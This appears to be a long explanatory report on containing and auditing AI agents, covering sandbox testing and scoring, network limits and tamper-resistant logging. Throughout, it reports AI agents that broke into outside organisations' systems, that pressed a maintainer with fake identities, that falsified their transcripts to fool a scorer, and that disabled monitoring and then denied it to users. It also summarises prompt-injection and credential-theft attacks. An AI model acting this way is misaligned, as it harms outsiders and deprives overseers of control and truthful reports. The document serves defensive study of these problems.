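In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it said it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of its re-runs. An operator therefore can't count on a model to notice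 a missing boundary and stop.

The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the 141,006 runs quickly, and had missed a set of records from other runs with internet access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and continued until its budget ran out. OpenAI's agents had also had an impossible task and no working way to give up.

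Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records the filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is some reassurance, though the filter and Claude could both have missed incidents.

The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that Google had a similar case, in which its Gemini model interfered with some real websites.

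### How to test a boundary

The direct way to check a boundary is to attempt, from inside the sandbox, everything that the policy forbids. For the online shop's bug-fixing agent, a test script might include these attempts:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Connect to an unlisted site, by name and by numeric address | The supervisor refuses and records the attempt |
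| Send a query to an outside name server | No query leaves the sandbox |
| Reach an unlisted site through a permitted service, such as the package index | The service does not fetch it |
| Post a comment on GitHub | The supervisor refuses the POST request |
| Write outside the workspace, or to a protected configuration file | The operating system refuses |
| Use a credential placeholder at the wrong site | The supervisor does not insert the real token |
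| Leave a file in any shared service, then look for it from a second sandbox | The second sandbox finds nothing |

The script should also attempt a few permitted actions. If those fail too, the test itself may be broken, and the refusals don't show that the isolation works. For the connection tests, the operator should use a destination it controls and check there whether any data arrived, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't rule out that some got through.

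Testing the isolation once isn't enough, because a software update, a new allowlist entry or a different test supplier can open a path that was closed last week. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation. It admits that it had been relying largely on that configuration as a single layer of defence.

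When a forbidden action succeeds, the operator should stop the agents before looking for the cause, because the operator has misunderstood the system and the same mistake may affect other sandboxes. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI's on-call staff let their run continue after the alert in June.

A script finds only the paths that someone listed, so Anthropic wants its partners to use the model under test to find others. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the trial, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends running the trial at length because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs.

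A short calculation supports that advice. If a model fails to escape in n independent attempts, the highest escape rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

After 300 failed escape attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 50 escapes in an evaluation of 5,000 runs. The number would probably be lower, since the model isn't trying to escape in most runs. Rare behaviour is hard to find through repeated trials. Claude broke into outside systems in six of the 141,006 runs in the first search, or one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A script that tried to open a web page from the misconfigured environments would have exposed the fault on its first attempt.

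Anthropic's rules for partners cover the task as well as the sandbox. Testers should confirm that each challenge is solvable and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). When such a claim was false, Claude used it as a reason to treat real companies as simulated.

### Scoring a sandbox

Test results are hard to compare between products, partly because people use the word "sandbox" for anything from a container to a separate machine. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a common scale. The taxonomy, which a developer published in March 2026 and which is still under community review, divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

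- 0: there is no enforcement.
- 1: enforcement depends on the agent's cooperation, so a program can ignore it.
- 2: software that the agent can't bypass from inside enforces the rule, but the operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the protection is structural, meaning that the hardware provides it or that the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

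There is also a score for how finely the operator can set each control, and a list of the systems the product runs on.

Suppose a software team buys a sandbox with strong virtual machines and sets up the rest in a hurry. The strength scores below follow the tables in the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*:

| Layer | What the team has | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A microVM for each task | 4 |
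| Resource limits | A fixed share of processor, memory and disk for each microVM | 4 |
| Files | A fresh system each session, with only the project folder shared | 4 |
| Network | A filtering proxy that programs can ignore | 1 |
| Credentials | All the team's keys, visible to the agent | 0 |
| Control of actions | A list of forbidden commands, matched by their wording | 1 |
| Monitoring and audit | A log of every command | 2 |

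This sandbox would do almost nothing to stop a hijacked agent from stealing the keys, despite its moderate average score of about 2.3. Under the taxonomy's rule for data theft, the file, network and credential layers must all score at least 2. The team could meet this rule by forcing all traffic through the proxy, which raises the network score to 2 or 3, and keeping the keys outside the sandbox, which raises the credential score to 4. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is strong virtual machines with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

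The scores mostly rate the kind of mechanism, so an unpatched microVM gets the same score of 4 as a well-maintained one. According to the scoring guide, scores based on documents are preliminary and need hands-on tests. The project also advises organisations to combine products and take the higher score at each layer, which can overrate the combination. For example, a product that keeps credentials outside the sandbox doesn't help if the other product still gives them to the agent.

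TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* recommends the taxonomy but points out that it has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as a way to shut agents down, and no score for how quickly a warning reaches a person. Its author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for developers and their agents, so he has a commercial interest in persuading readers that some sandboxes are much better than others.

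He also tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but found that the public accounts lacked most of the details he needed. He gave the network layer a 2. He gave credentials a 0 or 1 based on the ones the agents stole from Hugging Face, but that theft is mainly evidence of how well Hugging Face protected its keys, and only weak evidence about the sandbox.

### What an open network allowed

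In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task.

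Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

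None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines, because the open network already gave them access to the people and projects they targeted. Restricting the agents to sites that host tools might not have been enough, since GitHub is one of those sites and much of the activity happened there. A rule that let agents fetch from GitHub but not post to it would probably have blocked the malicious proposal. AISI had no comparison group with a closed or filtered network, so we can't tell from its runs how much such a rule would have helped overall.

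Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete as intended, but others went outside the task even when they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It now plans to require testers to justify internet access each time, build finer network controls into its cyber tests, and monitor runs as they happen.

Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes two researchers who emphasise different causes. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that people asked these systems to hack and the systems did, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers even though they have strong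 commercial reasons to remove it. Both can be right, since AISI chose the open network, and until developers can train the behaviour away, the network is the part an operator can control.

### Whether a sandbox can contain the most capable agents

The chief executive of Coder thinks the breakouts of 2026 happened because the sandboxes were poorly built, and that OpenAI's would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. The Anthropic and AISI cases partly support him, because the network was open in both. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. When it checked recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox software, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside systems.

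Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses the view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exploitable parts to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the only service they were allowed to use, so even a sandbox correctly configured against every known flaw can fail if a model finds new ones.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises a problem that remains even if no agent breaks out. He starts from the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in the shared package service. Personal assistants run by different people are also separate, but they exchange e-mails, chat messages and documents. An injected instruction could hijack one assistant and make it send the same instruction to the next. Green compares this to a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself between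 computers. He cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on such instructions, but says nobody has yet seen such a worm outside tests.

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, makes a related point about the assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list. Sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach the booking system, but controlling whose bookings it may change there requires a separate check of each action.

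Much of the disagreement arises because "contain" can mean keeping an agent from reaching systems it was never meant to reach, or keeping it from doing harm. A sandbox can do the first, and for an agent that works offline on a copied set of files, that may be nearly all the protection it needs. But an agent that reads e-mail and sends replies can do harm without leaving its sandbox. Stronger virtual machines would not prevent this, so such an agent needs other safeguards too.

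### Anthropic's case for combining containment and safeguards

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for building the boundary first and then adding safeguards that influence how the model behaves. Its main reason is that every safeguard that relies on judgement, whether a person's or a model's, misses something:

- Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests for permission that they saw, and paid less attention as the requests mounted up.
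- An automatic classifier that replaces many of those approvals stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and lets about 17% through.
- In one standard test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on about 0.1% of single attempts, but on 5% to 6% when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

When Anthropic put its own product, Claude Code, in a sandbox that confined writes to the workspace and blocked the network by default, permission requests fell by 84%, which made supervision less tiring. The figure comes from Anthropic itself.

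The strength of the boundary varies with the product and its users. In the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on developers' computers under process rules, since developers are assumed to be able to judge a command before approving it. Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because most of its users can't be expected to read commands.

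A staged attack in February 2026 showed why Anthropic puts the boundary first. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards are meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for, but here the request came from the user. Only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the transfer.

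Boundaries have also failed at Anthropic, mostly in parts the company wrote itself. Established components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up in every product. Cowork's network filter permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the upload through because the destination was permitted. Under the taxonomy's rule for data theft, Cowork would probably have counted as protected, since its files, network and credentials all had controls that the agent could not simply ignore. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session token of the user's own virtual machine.

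How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two layers miss the same actions. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and the boundary fails to stop 5% of those (an invented figure), only 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.85% get past both. But the actions the classifier misses may be the ones that look legitimate and use a permitted route. The boundary would probably allow those too, so 5% would be too low.

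A safeguard can also fail along with the model it monitors. In its September analysis, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. For a high-risk agent, at least one layer should enforce a fixed rule regardless of the model's explanations, as a network filter does.

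### Cutting off live internet access

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases, from other evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins.

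The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after receiving instructions to stop before that step. In another run, a model filed a police tip with invented information, which the site flagged as spam and did not forward. The models in these tests had a web tool that could submit forms, and an instruction was a weak substitute for removing that ability.

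Anthropic responded by extending its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes the change as cutting off live web access for those evaluations. The company also added tools that detect and block unsafe web actions, and says the tools stopped all the reported cases when tested on them. This test is limited because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

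The decision puts containment ahead of realism. In July, Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of testing with internet access against the risk. An offline test protects outsiders but reveals less about how an agent will behave on the live web, where many customers will use it. Saved copies of websites can fill part of the gap. For example, testers can give an agent a copy of a police tip form and see whether it submits the form, without sending anyone a false report.

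## Why an agent should not write its own log

Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching the records of earlier test runs, and a search like that is only as reliable as the records. The case for keeping an agent away from its own audit log has three steps:

1. People need a log most when something has gone wrong, so it has to be accurate even when the agent it describes is at fault.
2. An agent that can change the log can make it agree with the agent's own account of events, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent.
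3. The operator therefore has to keep the log where neither the agent nor anyone acting through it can change it.

A short calculation shows how much the second step matters. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent sent a customer list to an outsider, then checks the log and finds no sign of it. Let q be the chance that the log would look clean even if the agent had sent the list. If an innocent agent's log always looks clean, the chance that this agent is guilty is now

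0.1q ÷ (0.1q + 0.9).

If a separate component keeps the log and misses 5% of such transfers, the chance falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If a guilty agent could edit the log and always would, q is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, so the investigator learns nothing from the log.

A log that an agent could have edited loses its value even if the agent left it unchanged, because an investigator usually can't tell whether it was edited and must allow for the possibility. This is also bad for an honest agent and the staff who run it, because a log they could have changed can't be used to clear them.

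### A request to clean up

An agent can delete logs without meaning any harm. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an update agent write access across the file systems of company devices to install patches. An insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them, but the agent's own permissions let it do so.

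The agent is only complying with the malicious insider's request, and an honest employee who was short of disk space could have sent the same message and got the same result. Training the model to be truthful would not help, because the agent could delete the logs and truthfully report that it had done so. Taking away its permission to delete them prevents the deletion whatever the reason for the request.

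The deleted files were firewall logs, not the agent's own log. A firewall log records network traffic and may be the best evidence of what an intruder did on another machine. An operator who protected only the agent's activity log would still have lost the firewall logs. The agencies recommend "no write access to logs", which is broad enough to cover both kinds, and operators should read it that way.

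### Six permissions

"Write access" is a loose term. A program that can write to an ordinary file can usually add lines to it, overwrite them or empty the file. Logging involves six permissions, which an operator can grant or refuse separately:

| Permission | Should a high-risk agent hold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a record | Yes, through the recording component and within a size limit | The agent's stated plan and reasons help investigators |
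| Write to the log file directly | No | It could forge an entry that seems to come from another component |
| Alter existing records | No | It could make the log match its own account; a correction can go in as a new record |
| Delete records | No, though it may pass on a request | It could remove evidence, and readers may not notice the gap |
| Read the log | Usually not, though staff can give it a filtered copy | Logs often contain secrets and show which actions raise an alert |
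| Configure logging or switch it off | No | It could prevent a record from ever existing |

An agent can safely submit records only if the recording component itself adds the time and the agent's identity and marks each entry as the agent's statement. The component also needs to limit how much the agent can submit, because many logs have a fixed amount of space and discard the oldest entries to make room. Without a limit, an agent can push out older records even if it has no permission to delete them.

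Letting an agent read raw logs is risky because they hold a lot of sensitive text. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording the work of coding agents, reports that a search of logs from 45 sessions found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. People had typed 44 of these into their prompts. The other 1,282 were in the agents' own messages and tool commands, because agents repeat secrets they have seen. Many of the matches may have been false alarms. Only 208 were high-confidence, and those came from five access tokens. But one live token is enough to cause a breach, and an agent that can read old logs may find a credential that the operator had kept out of its sandbox. The Soei system filters records before storing them, and a search of its own log found no such strings.

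The permission to configure logging is the easiest for operators to overlook, because an agent that uses it leaves every existing record intact. Anyone with this permission can turn logging off, or leave it running but make the log useless by changing which events the system records, how long it keeps them or who receives its alerts.

### Self-reports and observations

A self-report is an agent's own account of what it did. The clearest example is the message at the end of a job in which the model says it fixed the bug and ran the tests. The harness's log of the agent's tool calls is also a self-report. The model doesn't write that log, but the harness is part of the agent, and anyone who takes over the harness controls what goes into the log. An observation comes from another component that the action passes through or affects, such as a mail gateway that logs a delivery or a database that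 logs a changed row.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares an agent's own log with a mail gateway's record in a constructed example. A firm uses an agent to e-mail documents and requires a person to approve each external e-mail with an attachment. The agent's log for March has valid digital signatures and lists three such e-mails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The signatures authenticate the three entries but cannot reveal that one is missing.

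The gateway's record doesn't explain why the fourth e-mail is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out, the firm needs a record of which program connected to the gateway, which is one more reason to give each agent its own identity.

Zhao also proves that reading the agent's log more carefully cannot make up for the missing observation. Two possible histories show why. In one, the agent sent e-mails A and B, both with approval. In the other, it also sent C without approval and left C out of its log. The log lists only A and B in both cases, so any method of judging that uses only the log must reach the same verdict on both. Whether that verdict is that the agent complied or that it broke the rule, it would be wrong for one of the histories. The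 only sound verdict is that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Signatures don't change this, because the signed entries are the same in both histories. Hash chains, which a later section explains, don't change it either if they cover only what the agent chose to submit.

The agent's log can still be evidence against it. If the log lists an e-mail that is missing from a complete list of approvals kept by someone else, the agent broke the policy. One such e-mail disproves the firm's claim that a person approves every e-mail, but proving the claim takes evidence about every e-mail the agent sent.

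These proofs assume that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent component always records accurately. Neither assumption fully holds in practice, because language models sometimes report work they haven't done and gateways have faults. Comparing the two records in both directions helps with both problems, since an e-mail that appears only in the agent's log is also worth investigating. *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023), which concerns logs of how employers use data about their staff, similarly defines a log's integrity as completeness and correctness, and treats integrity as necessary for holding anyone accountable.

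*Hearsay* (2026) tested how well readers can check a log written only by the harness. Five harnesses ran fourteen tasks, then AI models from three vendors and a panel of people answered questions about the runs from the records. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten. But when the researchers altered the records, the best reader noticed only half of the changes, and the two readers best at naming faults could not tell what a harness had left out. If the investigator in the customer list example also had a 50% chance of noticing a change, and the agent always altered its log, a clean-looking log would lower the investigator's suspicion only from 10% to about 5%.

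The researchers then had the sandbox keep its own record of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records showed what the harness had omitted and added. Zhao notes that, in the study, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 inserted omissions and fabrications, while the outside record flagged all 28. The number of planted faults is small, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about the two histories.

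Investigators still need self-reports, because an observation rarely explains why an agent acted. A gateway can show that an e-mail went to a journalist at 15:40 with a certain file attached, but not whether the agent misread its instructions, picked the wrong address or followed a command hidden in a document. The agent's stated reasons suggest where to look, even if they turn out to be wrong. The agencies therefore advise operators to check agents' reports against system logs and to flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does.

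Investigators should probably read the observations before the agent's self-report, because the self-report can bias how they read everything else. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

### How agents keep their logs at present

Most current agents do not follow the rule. *Hearsay* examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in every one, only the harness wrote the record of a run. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple text log that malicious tools, or add-on instructions from third parties, can overwrite. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches and found only two with any protection designed to reveal tampering with the log.

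Pirch and colleagues also tried to tamper with the log files of four open-source agents, acting as an outsider who can only send the agent messages. They succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw within three attempts each, and failed against Nanobot. The attack on NemoClaw worked even though it runs the whole agent inside a sandbox. A sandbox restricts the agent's access to what is outside, so it can't protect a log that the agent can reach from inside. Nanobot may have done better because the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default, but they don't explain the difference.

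Like the earlier findings on these four agents, the results may not apply to vendor-hosted agents. They do show that the weakness comes from poor design rather than a lack of suitable technology. Linux has long let administrators mark a file so that programs can add to it but not change its existing contents.

Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the runtime should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only or reveal tampering. This would stop a malicious tool from overwriting the log, but a faulty or hijacked runtime could still omit any entry. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies from published manuals. A high-risk agent also needs a recorder outside the runtime, and the next section describes how to build one.

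### What agents have done to their records

During the Hugging Face intrusion, at least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts. OpenAI had picked most of the transcripts by searching for use of the shared message board, so these are not general rates. The falsifications the researchers found were obvious tests, and in every case they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

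The researchers found no case in which an agent changed an entry after OpenAI had stored it, though they couldn't rule it out. Some agents realised that they could edit the log files inside their own containers, and correctly concluded that the real record was kept elsewhere. This is modest evidence that storing the record outside the agent's container helps prevent later editing. It didn't keep false information out of the record, because the falsified parts were already false when the system first recorded them. The recorder therefore has to get its information from a source the agent doesn't control.

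On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while doing ordinary coding work, had weakened or removed the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. The company said both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and had then taken routine instructions as permission to weaken it (*OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, The Straits Times). CNA reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

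*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases that show why configuration needs its own rule. In one, the monitor kept recording, but the agent had suppressed the alerts, so no person heard about what the monitor found. In the other, the agent removed the monitor. As Zorz describes them, neither agent altered a stored record, so a rule against editing logs would not have covered either case.

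The agents' self-reports were also unreliable. The first told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out the suppressed alerts. The second finished the job without mentioning the monitor and denied removing it when the user asked.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is testing whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. The answer matters a great deal for training but much less for permissions, since an agent that can't configure its monitoring can't switch it off for either reason. OpenAI has updated the automatic reviewer of its coding agents' actions to block attempts to evade monitoring. It also plans to stop any workload that lacks adequate monitoring, which is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising the attempt.

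### Separation of duties

Organisations applied the same rule to people long before they had AI agents. The employee who makes payments usually doesn't also check them against the bank statement, because someone who did both could steal money and hide the loss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this principle in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should perform and to set access permissions to match. NIST gives the example that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions.

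NIST's control AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information", requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. This covers much of what an agent could do by configuring the logging, as well as tampering with the records directly. An optional addition to AU-9 lets only a small group of privileged users manage logging. NIST explains that privileged users who are being audited could make the audit unreliable by inhibiting the logging or changing the records, and an agent with broad permissions is in the same position.

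AU-9 alone would not stop an agent from altering its own log, because it prohibits only unauthorised changes. The organisation in the patching scenario had given its agent write access to the whole file system, so it could have argued that the deletion was authorised. AC-5 closes this gap if the organisation treats acting and recording as separate duties and never grants both to the same agent. NIST wrote AC-5 with people in mind, so the organisation itself has to extend it to agents.

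Giving the two duties to separate agents is not enough if one can give the other orders. In OpenAI's first case, a subagent warned against silencing the alerts, then silenced them when the agent in charge told it to. The agent in charge could use the subagent's permissions by giving it orders. Similarly, if the team that runs an agent also administers its log, the team controls the log even though the agent doesn't, so the log will be weak evidence in any dispute about how the team set up the agent.

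### Requests to delete logs

An organisation can't keep every log forever, because disks fill up and privacy law may require it to remove personal data after a time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

In the patching scenario, the supervisor would let the agent install the patch but hold the request to delete the firewall logs. A reviewer would see which records the deletion would remove, what period they cover and who first asked for it. The reviewer has to be someone other than the person who asked, or the insider could approve the deletion. Another optional part of AU-9 requires two people to authorise the deletion. Once they agree, separate software deletes the records, so the agent never needs permission to delete them. The system keeps a note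 of what was removed and who approved it.

Anthropic's figures on permission prompts suggest that reviewers who see too many requests stop reading them. The log's administrators can avoid this by deleting old records on a fixed schedule, such as after a year. Any other deletion request is then unusual enough to deserve attention. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent asked to "clean up" might reasonably classify the job as housekeeping that needs no approval.

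### Notes and memory

The rule still lets agents keep the notes they need, as long as those notes are kept outside the audit log. An agent on a long job, for example, has to remember what it has tried, and a personal assistant has to remember its user's preferences.

An agent should have full control of its notes and none over its audit log. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents regularly shorten their notes by rewriting some and discarding others. An audit log shortened this way would be worthless. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied already keep their memory in separate text files, so there is no technical obstacle to this arrangement.

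Separating an agent from its log is harder when the harness uses one session transcript as both the model's working memory and the record of what happened. When the transcript gets too long, the harness summarises it and the original detail is lost. Pirch and colleagues class session histories and log files as temporary data, which an agent doesn't strictly need and can delete after a task. However, investigators may need the same data months later. The operator should therefore have another component copy each event to the audit log as it happens, before the harness shortens anything.

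Agents also sometimes need to read logs. For example, an agent fixing a crash in an online shop needs the shop's error log. Staff can give it a copy with the secrets removed, and it can search, cut or annotate that copy freely.

An agent's memory can be evidence. If an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's notes and the agent later deletes it, investigators who have only the current notes will not see why the agent misbehaved. The agent can still edit its notes, provided that another component saves each version.

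## Recording an agent's actions from outside its reach

An operator can place a recorder in the agent's own software, in a gateway that handles its tool calls, in the operating-system kernel, in the host beneath a virtual machine, or on a separate protected machine. A recorder further from the agent is harder for the agent to disable, but it usually captures less about the agent's purpose.

| Place | What the recorder captures | What it misses | What would silence it |
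|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Prompts, stated reasons and declared tool calls | What a command does once it has started | Control of the agent |
| Tool gateway | Each call routed through it, and the decision on that call | The call's effects, and actions by any other route | Control of the gateway, or a way around it |
| Kernel of the agent's machine | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The purpose, unless it also captures the model's traffic | Administrator rights or a kernel flaw on that machine |
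| Host beneath a VM | Whatever crosses the VM's boundary, and sometimes the VM's memory | The meaning of much that happens inside | An escape to the host, or a dishonest host administrator |
| Separate protected machine | All traffic and file requests that pass through it | Work that never leaves the agent's machine | A flaw in the recorder, its hardware or its firmware |

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case that illustrates the differences. In this attack, a hijacked agent writes a script and adds it to the computer's list of hourly jobs. An hour later, after the agent has finished, the computer's scheduler runs the script, which gives an outsider control of the machine.

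### In the agent's software or a gateway

Logging tools built into an agent would record the request and the creation of the hourly job, but not the script running an hour later. They can miss just as much while the agent is still working. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can escape them with a single shell command. The log may contain only a successful call to run a script, and not what the script changed.

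These logs are also easy to falsify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found that each wrote its transcript to files that its own tools could modify. Two rewrote their transcripts in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. When resuming a session, all three loaded a forged entry as though the user had written it. Tampering with a transcript can therefore give the agent new instructions as well as mislead investigators.

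A tool gateway is a program that receives the agent's tool calls, checks them and passes on the permitted ones. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that has no audit trail by default, according to *MCP-38* (2026). The gateway in *Governed MCP* (2026) adds one. It records each call's time, agent and tool, along with the decision and the check that determined it. Recording a call takes less than a millionth of a second. The gateway stores the call's arguments, such as the text of a database query, only as a fingerprint. An investigator who suspects a particular query can test it against the fingerprint, but can't read the query from the log.

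*Auditable Agents* therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the log and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. Storing the full arguments would improve the second measure but also put more secrets in the log.

### In the kernel

A recorder in the kernel captures a command's effects whichever tool the agent used. But its records look much the same whether an agent is writing a data-analysis script or a hijacked agent is writing a malicious one.

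AgentSight addresses this by also capturing the agent's exchanges with its model, at the point where the text is not encrypted. It then matches each reply from the model to the actions that followed. The evidence for a match is that the agent started the program responsible, that the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or that the same file name or address appears in both. AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% in three coding tasks.

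This kind of matching fails for the hourly job, because the scheduler isn't one of the agent's programs and the delay is far too long. Bao and colleagues' system instead gives each exchange with the model a number and attaches it to the programs the agent starts and the files it writes. When the scheduler opens the script, the number passes to the scheduler's process and then to the connection it makes. In the researchers' test, the system traced the connection back to the original request. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

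It also traced a second staged attack, in which one session planted an instruction in a file and a later session obeyed it. Two successes don't establish how reliable the method is, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the numbers fail to follow a real connection or spread to unrelated activity.

Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel boundary as tamper-proof, but that is true only while the agent doesn't control the kernel. An agent that gains administrator rights on its machine may be able to switch off the recorder.

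### In the host or on a separate machine

The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can observe a VM from outside. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) lists as the main advantages that software in the VM can't modify the hypervisor and that the hypervisor can examine the VM's whole state. But the hypervisor reads raw memory and has to work out which bytes represent a file or a running program. *RealmEye* (2026) notes that observing VMs from the hypervisor, a technique that dates from 2003, has traditionally required the hypervisor to be trusted. A confidential VM hides its memory from the hypervisor, so RealmEye moves the observer into the processor's firmware.

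*Tracekit Box* avoids the interpretation problem by recording only what crosses the VM's boundary, such as a connection or a changed file. It labels its own records, including those of its settings and people's approvals, as trusted, and facts derived from the VM's messages as untrusted. Investigators can then tell which entries the agent may have influenced.

The agent can't forge entries from inside the VM, but someone on the host might. All the records in the *Tracekit Box* paper came from a development set-up in which any program running under the signer's host account could sign a false entry. If the signer has its own account, only the host's administrator and whoever controls that account can do this.

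A separate machine can protect the recorder from the host as well. NVIDIA says its BlueField processors run security monitoring outside the server's main system, so an intruder in the server doesn't automatically control the monitoring. Airlock, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, achieves a similar separation with a second VM on the same computer.

### Actions that bypass the recorder

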